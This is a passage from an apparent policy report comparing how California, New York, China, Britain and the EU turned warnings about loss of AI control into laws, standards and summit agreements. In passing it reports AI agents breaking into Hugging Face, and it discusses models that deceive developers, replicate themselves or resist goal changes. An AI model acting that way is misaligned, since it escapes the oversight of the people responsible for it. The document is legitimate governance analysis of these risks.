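While federal officials rejected the warnings, California and New York passed laws based on them. These laws matter outside the two states because most of the leading American AI laboratories are in California and few companies would give up customers in New York.

California's first attempt to regulate advanced AI, SB 1047, failed. Before the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, its sponsors removed a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements. They also lowered the duty on developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care". Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI argued that the issue should be left to the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it covered only the largest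 and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous.

Newsom nevertheless agreed in his veto message that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acts, which is the weak form of the precautionary principle. He appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state concentrate on transparency, and he signed SB 53 three months later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December.

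| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Required, with yearly outside audits | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
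| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Dropped from the final version |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Between 2024 and 2025, the states dropped most measures for stopping a dangerous model but kept disclosure requirements. California's SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, outside audits or general duty of care, though it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The New York legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and said that it built on California's framework. SB 53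 had not yet taken effect when she signed, so New York can't have been learning from its results. New York was more likely emulating California and trying to spare companies two different sets of rules.

SB 53's definitions go further than the duties it imposes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way this could happen. California has therefore recognised loss of control as a legal category, which none of the summit declarations could do.

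This category may still miss early warnings. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July breach met that description. Duball reports that a class action over the breach, filed in San Francisco, already cites the law to counter the defence that OpenAI's agents acted autonomously.

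The open letters may have contributed to these laws, whose wording clearly comes from the same debate, but the order of events also fits other explanations. Democratic governors had a political reason to act where a Republican president would not, and the companies had little to lose from SB 53, since most of them already published safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. The drafting history is clearer evidence of which parts of the warning survived opposition. Lawmakers agreed on how to describe a catastrophe but could not agree to ban releases that might cause one.

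### Critics of both camps

Some American critics reject the dispute between precaution and acceleration. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that people who promote AGI and people who warn about it support the same myth, that AI is supremely powerful. It said this myth attracts investors, makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. It also argued that warnings about extinction encourage the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, an idea it connects with increasingly aggressive export controls.

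AI Now's evidence is strongest on commercial motives. It cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and the initiative failed by its own standards. That failure is relevant to any government told that AGI is near and a rival is close behind.

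The claim that today's models are shallow has become harder to defend. AI Now relied partly on a March 2025 survey of AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey is weak evidence about danger, since a system can cause harm without matching people at everything. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, caused harm even though they were not AGI by most definitions.

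AI Now also says that existential-risk arguments have narrowed the debate to whether to speed up or slow down AI development. This may be true in Washington, but it is less true in the states. Duball notes that state legislators have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, which are subjects that involve present harms. They did so in the same years that California and New York passed their laws on catastrophic risk.

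A more systematic study of executives' language suggests that the two sides differ more than AI Now allows. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for excessive trust in technology as the solution to social problems. He identified 19 powerful executives and investors and collected 32 of their essays, book chapters and blog posts. He kept 14 of these texts, two each by Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

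Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. For instance, a promise of utopia counts for the doctrine, and a non-technical remedy counts against it. The labels he considers most important count double, and he converts the totals to a rate per 1,000 words. A text's score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against it.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were extreme in its favour, one of which includes the line "Our enemy is the Precautionary Principle". Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy leaned strongly against it. Ten of the fourteen texts combined a promise of utopia with the claim that technology drives progress. Authors often acknowledged a risk only to introduce another technological solution.

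The scoring counts some precautions as faith in technology. Suppose an executive writes 1,000 words, including one sentence that admits a model might escape control and one that proposes better monitoring software. The admission scores one point against the doctrine and the proposal scores two points for it, so the essay has a net score in favour of the doctrine. Much of AI safety research consists of such proposals.

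Pérez-Urbina also finds that faith in technology generally increased after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Only four of the fourteen texts, by three authors, are older than that. Both of Andreessen's texts are from 2023, so part of the increase may come from a different mix of authors in the later group. The selection leaves out social media posts and most interviews, and has nothing by Musk or by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. It also ends in March 2025, more than a year before the executives began to call for pacing.

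### Is opposition to data centres a form of precaution?

Many Americans are trying to stop new AI data centres without mentioning AGI. They usually complain to county boards and zoning hearings about electricity bills, water, noise or the loss of farmland. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker nevertheless blames part of this opposition on Amodei's warnings, which he thinks have turned the public against AI, made construction harder and endangered American leadership. Amodei answers that the cause is a "crisis of trust", and that companies have yet to deliver the benefits they promised.

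The available evidence suggests that local opposition to data centres is a separate movement. Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states between May 2024 and March 2025, well before the companies' appeals of 2026. In the message tests described earlier, extinction was the least effective subject for mobilising people. The two groups also want different things. If a developer moved its data centre to the next county or to another country, many of the neighbours would be satisfied, but people who fear losing control of AI would gain nothing.

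Some opponents of data centres also warn about advanced AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres and warned that superintelligent AI might escape human control. A moratorium would limit the computing power available for training, which is one way to slow AI down. Opponents of data centres, whatever their reasons, could therefore delay AI more than a voluntary accord does.

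A survey could separate the motives fairly easily by asking opponents about two imaginary projects. One would be an ordinary data centre that uses a great deal of water and power but runs no advanced AI. The other would train frontier models but have its own clean electricity, use almost no water and make no noise. People who object only to the first are protecting their town, while people who object only to the second are closer to the view in the open letters.

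## China: how officials and researchers take up and change the warnings

Chinese officials warn that people could lose control of AI, and a national standards committee has made preventing this one of its principles. But the rules that Chinese companies must obey deal mainly with other dangers, such as forbidden content and weak cybersecurity.

### Comparing Chinese and American documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages to find out where the two countries mean the same thing. The documents include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies release with new models. The researchers collected them in April 2024 and left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes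 AI to a domestic audience.

They marked 430 passages and sorted them by risk and by proposed remedy. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed in each category, and resolved their disagreements through discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the passages agreed, and moderate if the passages agreed in part but had an important difference.

Among the risks, the overlap was strong for unreliable systems and for users' lack of information about them. It was moderate for bias, cybersecurity, failure under unusual conditions, interpretability and dangerous capabilities, and weak only for privacy. The countries agreed less about remedies. Even where they used the same words, they often had something different in mind:

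| Subject | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Often something that governance can improve | Mostly an inherent problem of "black-box" algorithms |
| Help with chemical weapons | A security threat, judged by how much AI adds to what people could already do | Mainly a kind of forbidden content |
| Adversarial testing | Mainly for powerful general-purpose models | For all kinds of AI |
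| Outside audits | Desirable because they are independent | An option for companies that can't do the work themselves |

China and the United States differ mainly in emphasis on interpretability. The Chinese AI company SenseTime refers to an "interpretability risk", while China's industry ministry also connects interpretability with new governance methods. The difference could still cause trouble in a negotiation. If both governments promised to work on interpretability, American officials might expect to exchange research tools, while Chinese officials might expect limits on using systems that nobody understands.

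The difference over chemical weapons matters more in practice. CAICT, a government-affiliated Chinese research institute, put hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its safety tests, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A content test checks whether a model gives a prohibited answer, while a capability test checks whether the model helps a beginner get further than a search engine would. A model could pass the content test by refusing to answer and still have the dangerous ability, which somebody might later unlock.

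Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, which the American documents discussed much more. But government agencies supplied 85% of the American passages, many of them from President Biden's revoked executive order, while companies supplied almost half of the Chinese ones. So some of the differences may be between governments and companies rather than between countries. All the documents also predate the official framework that brought loss of control into Chinese guidance.

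### What Chinese institutions have adopted

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. The 2025 edition added preventing loss of control as a principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control.

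The committee goes further in the Chinese preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development as models learn autonomously and improve themselves recursively, and it urges vigilance in case the speed and direction of that development exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. This is close to the main worry in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that had appeared less than two months earlier. The committee may have reached the idea independently, because Chinese researchers can read the same technical papers and observe the same models. It also draws a different conclusion from the letter, making innovation and development the "first priority", although the same sentence describes preventing risks as the starting point and goal of the committee's work.

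Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. But regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television (杭州网, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company that depends on a regulator's goodwill may therefore feel pressure to follow it.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe most of the other relevant measures:

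| Measure | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim rules on generative AI (2023) | Registration and a security assessment before release, mostly about content and users' rights | Yes, for providers whose services could influence public opinion |
| Cybersecurity Law (updated 2025) | Monitoring and assessment of AI risks, among many other subjects | Yes, as national law |
| National emergency plan (2025) | AI incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases | On government bodies, not developers |
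| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024–2026) | Many risks, including loss of control | No |
| Company safety commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Tests before release and throughout a model's life | No, a voluntary pledge |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework (2025) | Limits for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | No |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists' statements on red lines and emergencies | No |

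The emergency plan is fairly good evidence that Chinese leaders take large AI accidents seriously, because its main readers are Chinese officials. In April 2025 Xi Jinping also told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. They may be right, but the plan also lists data security, so officials may have had large leaks or system failures in mind.

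China's emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. The standards committee TC260 has applied these four stages to generative AI in non-binding guidelines. This is roughly what Acharya's theory of localisation predicts, since the guidelines fit a new danger into an existing emergency system.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is more specific about catastrophe. The laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, as an example for developers to adopt. Developers who follow it test a model repeatedly during development and after release. If the model reaches a "yellow line", they add safeguards and oversight before they continue. If it crosses a "red line", they may have to restrict further development or cancel the release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.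 The recommended tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Such questions are a rough measure, because someone can know the right answers and still be unable to grow a pathogen.

Chinese companies have made promises too, but outsiders can't easily check them. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five others signed the updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but has not published the results.

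The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest case of people carrying the warning between China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI, which included replicating itself autonomously and deceiving regulators. In September 2024, a group that included the Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. TC260 released its draft emergency guide three months later. The group's call may have influenced the guide, but the committee may already have been working on it.

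Zhang and colleagues want regulators to go beyond these voluntary texts by requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safeguards.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which is usually protection from accidents, and security, which is usually protection from enemies. TC260 translates it as "safety" in the English title of its framework and as part of "cybersecurity" in its own name. One sentence of the framework uses *anquan* both for the "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security that Chinese diplomats promote and in reference to the risks of AI.

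The double meaning makes the warning easier to adopt, because officials can add loss of control to work they already do on cybersecurity or political stability. Wang's commentary, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published on its website, describes the framework's purpose as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

This ambiguity also makes agreement with foreigners easier to reach and harder to interpret. If an American scientist and a Chinese official both support "AI safety", the scientist may be thinking of a model that resists shutdown and the official of one that spreads forbidden political content. Translation from Chinese can also mislead. The emergency plan seems closer to the Western warnings if a translator writes that its AI incidents concern "safety" rather than "security", the word Zhang and colleagues use.

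### Safety as a global public good

Chinese officials and scholars change the substance of the warnings as well as the vocabulary. They often call AI safety a "global public good", meaning that it benefits everyone and no country should keep it to itself. This makes sense for some safety research. For example, if a laboratory found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users, sharing it would make every country safer.

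The phrase also contains a claim about power. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains it as an argument that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risk, and describes this as a narrative that challenges Western dominance. The American open letters mostly blame laboratories that race each other, and call for tests or a slowdown. In the Chinese version, some of the blame falls on states that exclude others from the technology or from decisions about it, and the main remedy is a larger role for the United Nations.

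Yi Zeng, who signed the March 2023 letter, later led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has a chapter on major risks, followed by one on inclusiveness that calls for every country to be able to develop and use AI on equal terms. It proposes a system centred on the UN, and criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for reducing countries' willingness to cooperate. Zeng has evidently not dropped the letter's warning, but he now presents it together with a call for equal access.

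The foreign ministry gave a similar answer when a journalist asked about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, wanted safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. In this account he neither supported nor rejected a slowdown.

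China is an unusual advocate for countries without AI, because it has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power and several leading developers. But it is also complaining partly on its own behalf, since American controls deny its companies the most advanced chips. The argument for wider access therefore serves both China and many poorer countries, though their interests would conflict if those countries wanted access to something China controls.

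### Suspicions about motives

A sceptic could read Chinese talk of AI safety as mostly diplomacy. Officials have included loss of control in guidance but have not required developers to test for it. Supporting the UN requires little of China and appeals to developing countries. TC260 publishes its framework in Chinese and English, so it clearly wants foreign readers.

The emergency plan and Xi's instructions to the Politburo are harder to explain this way. The government has its own reasons to fear uncontrollable AI. It already makes companies register systems that could influence public opinion, and it is unlikely to want a system that neither the company nor the state could direct. Chinese leaders can believe in the danger and still describe it in the terms that win them the most support abroad.

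There is a corresponding suspicion that Americans use warnings to restrain China. Dong argues that when Americans talk about existential risk and frontier models, they present Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. If only a few trusted companies can handle such models, keeping advanced chips from everyone else starts to look like a safety measure. Some Americans do argue this way. Anthropic opposes distillation partly because it could give an authoritarian government powerful AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

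But the dates don't support the claim that Americans invented the warnings for this purpose. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, the chip controls began in 2020, about three years before the open letters, and Bostrom's book predates both. Trump has also tightened the controls while calling the existential threat a hoax. His policy seems to rest on economic and military rivalry, and would probably exist without any fear of losing control of AI. The suspicion is more reasonable of companies that ask for limits on Chinese competitors.

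Dong argues more broadly that AI risk is "constructed", because nobody can prove which danger is greatest and so each country promotes the definition that suits it. This explains much of the choice of words but is little help in judging whether a danger is real. Dong accepts that technical research and safeguards are necessary however people define the risks.

Decisions that require a government to give up something it wants would be better evidence of its motives. In China, the clearest evidence would be a regulator delaying a profitable Chinese model because it could copy itself or evade oversight, even though its answers were politically acceptable. Mandatory tests for such abilities, with published results, would also count. If loss of control appeared in speeches and English translations but never in a binding Chinese standard, the diplomatic reading would become more convincing. A single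 deletion would not prove much. In 2024, for example, TC260 removed a reference to chemical and biological weapons from a draft standard, but its framework covers weapons of mass destruction.

If the United States restricts AI out of concern for safety, its restrictions should depend on how dangerous the models are. A government worried about unsafe models would place similar demands on American and Chinese laboratories and might relax a restriction if China accepted inspections, whereas one that wanted only to stay ahead would keep the restriction however safe Chinese models became. Sharing a method that prevents accidents would also suggest concern for safety, because it would help a rival without making the rival's models more capable.

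### The September summit and the AI dialogue

The United States and China had held AI talks in Geneva under President Biden, and they revived the idea of talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former American officials see another reason for safety talks, which they think give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

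Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, starting the day after Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN. The two leaders agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that the visit produced no other concrete result on AI. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control.

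The two governments published different names for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council to an "AI Dialogue". Yet the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is harmless while the governments are only talking, but any rule would need a definition that both accept.

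If AI agents escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could use the incident channel to tell Washington quickly that this was an accident and not an attack. The message could also help the hospital stop the intrusion. But Beijing would have to admit a failure and perhaps reveal what Chinese models can do, and Washington might not believe the explanation. Each government therefore has a reason to stay silent about the incidents for which the channel would be most useful.

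After the summit, a journalist asked whether China was moving towards the American preference for bilateral arrangements. Guo answered that the UN remained the main channel and that China would also talk to the United States (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China objects to governance by a few states, so it may find these talks hard to explain to other countries if the two powers start writing the rules by themselves.

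On 10 November Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a practical step because the document comparison showed that the two countries test for different things. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

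Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend an earlier agreement between Biden and Xi that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. It is unclear how far, because the sentence AsiaOne quoted from Bessent refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a system that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds.

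The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted more coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Xinhua may have left it out for brevity, or Chinese officials may regard it as a general principle rather than a commitment. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but Xinhua's account does not include the phrase "minimum guardrails" either.

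It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of the dialogue that the two governments had promised for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text on military AI, or a named office in each country to answer the incident channel, would be better evidence of progress than another promise to talk.

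## Britain and the European Union: turning warnings into rules

Britain and the European Union heard the same warnings in 2023 but turned them into different policies. The British government hired experts to test advanced models and passed no law on how companies develop them. The EU wrote duties for the most capable models into the AI Act, a product safety law it was already negotiating.

### How the warning reached the British government

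In March 2023 the British government thought it "premature" to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT. It left existing regulators to oversee how AI was used in their own fields. A medicines regulator, for instance, could check software that diagnoses patients, but nobody would supervise the company that had trained the underlying model. The government also announced £100 million for a taskforce on large models, partly to give Britain AI capabilities of its own.

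Ritchie and colleagues show how quickly the emphasis changed. In May the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced the Bletchley Park summit. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the March letter calling for a pause, to lead it. The taskforce later became the institute that tests models for the government.

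Within about three months of signing an open letter, Hogarth was running a public body with a large budget. People who spread warnings rarely get so close to a decision. The companies' influence is harder to judge, because Sunak had his own reasons to act. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and a summit was a fairly easy way to claim that role. Ritchie and colleagues also belong to the field they describe. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which organised a conference with the government's institute in 2024.

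Sunak accepted the danger but did not accept the case for a law. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that the public should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", but he also asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The weak form of the precautionary principle is meant to rule out this use of uncertainty as a reason for delay. Sunak could have replied that testing was also a precaution, but a tester without legal powers depends on companies for access.

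### Why the promised law has not come

Labour, then in opposition, attacked this position. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man", and its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election and repeated the promise in more general terms in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans. No bill followed. By January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, was promising to "test AI long before we regulate".

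Ritchie and colleagues think the government may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that can easily move elsewhere. Kyle, by then the responsible minister, pointed out that these companies outspent the British state on innovation, and he recommended "a bit of sense of humility" when dealing with them.

The pressure returned in September 2026, when more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

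The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him saying that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in the article considered this an overstatement. A developer who trains on unlicensed books risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright holders, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright law is also a poor defence against a model trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

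Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating, from too little understanding in 2023 to copyright in 2026, but their conclusion has changed less. Britain's dependence on a few foreign companies probably explains more than any of the arguments ministers made in public, and a minister gave it as the reason in December 2026.

### The British position in December 2026

On 12 October the government accepted the warning about loss of control more explicitly than before. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. He announced work on a plan for responding to them and on ways to verify companies' claims about their systems. He also said the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such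 as hospitals and drinking water, could cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses. If an agent got into a water company's network and somebody stopped it before it did damage, other companies could learn from the report.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them happening again, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation.

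Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the clause much more broadly, warning that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise them for refusing. A developer could become a "critical supplier" merely because an energy company used its model. The two descriptions are compatible, since a broad power can serve a narrow purpose, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

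Even on the broad reading, the clause reaches developers through the essential services they supply and is not a general law on frontier AI. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no such legal framework and listed ten gaps. The government has no statutory right to examine a model before release, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a release, even if its testers find a dangerous flaw that the company disputes. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with narrower rules and an international convention.

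The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying the matter was "not as easy" as passing a law. He mainly worried that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials had a similar worry that the government's testers could lose their early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which Reynolds could support while still opposing a legal duty.

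The evidence that regulation drives models away is thin. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The EU's additional four percentage points may be due to the AI Act, but also to privacy law, languages or commercial priorities. The figures also combine delays with refusals, and a week's delay would matter far less than a permanent refusal.

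Reynolds was wrong that no single country could pass such a law. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argued that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It is harder to know whether companies would accept those terms. Ritchie and colleagues concede that the British market is small enough for companies to leave, and recommend duties that resemble what companies already do voluntarily or for the EU. Such duties would make companies less likely to withdraw their models from Britain, because a company that has already tested a model for the EU would have little extra work to do. They would also add fairly little safety beyond the European rules, except where the EU failed to enforce them.

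### How the AI Act treats systemic risk

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by its use. Software that sorts job applications would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This worked poorly for general-purpose models, which can do both jobs and thousands of others. In June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI, and negotiators later created a stricter category for models with "systemic risk". The Act came into force in August 2024.

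The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition refers to the market because the EU based most of the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, so lawmakers had to turn a warning about the fate of humanity into a rule about goods and services.

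A developer whose model passes a threshold of training computation must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the stricter category. The Commission can also put a model into the category itself, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer then has four main duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
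- assess systemic risks and reduce them
- record serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

None of these duties depends on whether a model counts as AGI, so the dispute over how to define AGI doesn't affect them. The law still needs a way to decide which models are capable enough for the duties to apply.

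### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act raises the idea of loss of control in one of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but impose no duties. The Act's main duties do not mention it. According to the recital, international approaches have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed, contains the same ten words. This shared wording is some of the clearest evidence that a summit text influenced a law, because similar ideas alone can't show that one text drew on the other.

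A code of practice turned the recital into steps companies could follow. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters of 2023, was among the chairs. The final version of July 2025 requires companies that sign it to examine four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes of loss of control.

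Under the code, a company first decides how much risk it will accept and how to measure it. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and reports to the Commission's AI Office. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The rule is close to a conditional pause for a single model. Its weakness is that the company largely chooses its own limit, although the AI Office can challenge the choice.

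Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Supporters of the present-harms framing had a different complaint. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside loss of control, but the final list of four risks omits discrimination. Companies still have to consider other risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which ones are serious. People who feared that attention to catastrophe would displace attention to discrimination could cite this change. But the change affected only one part of the Act, and discrimination remains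 central to the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

### Simplification and enforcement

In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main remaining duties for two years. That November the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the member states took up in 2026. The proposal would delay the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that European companies needed relief.

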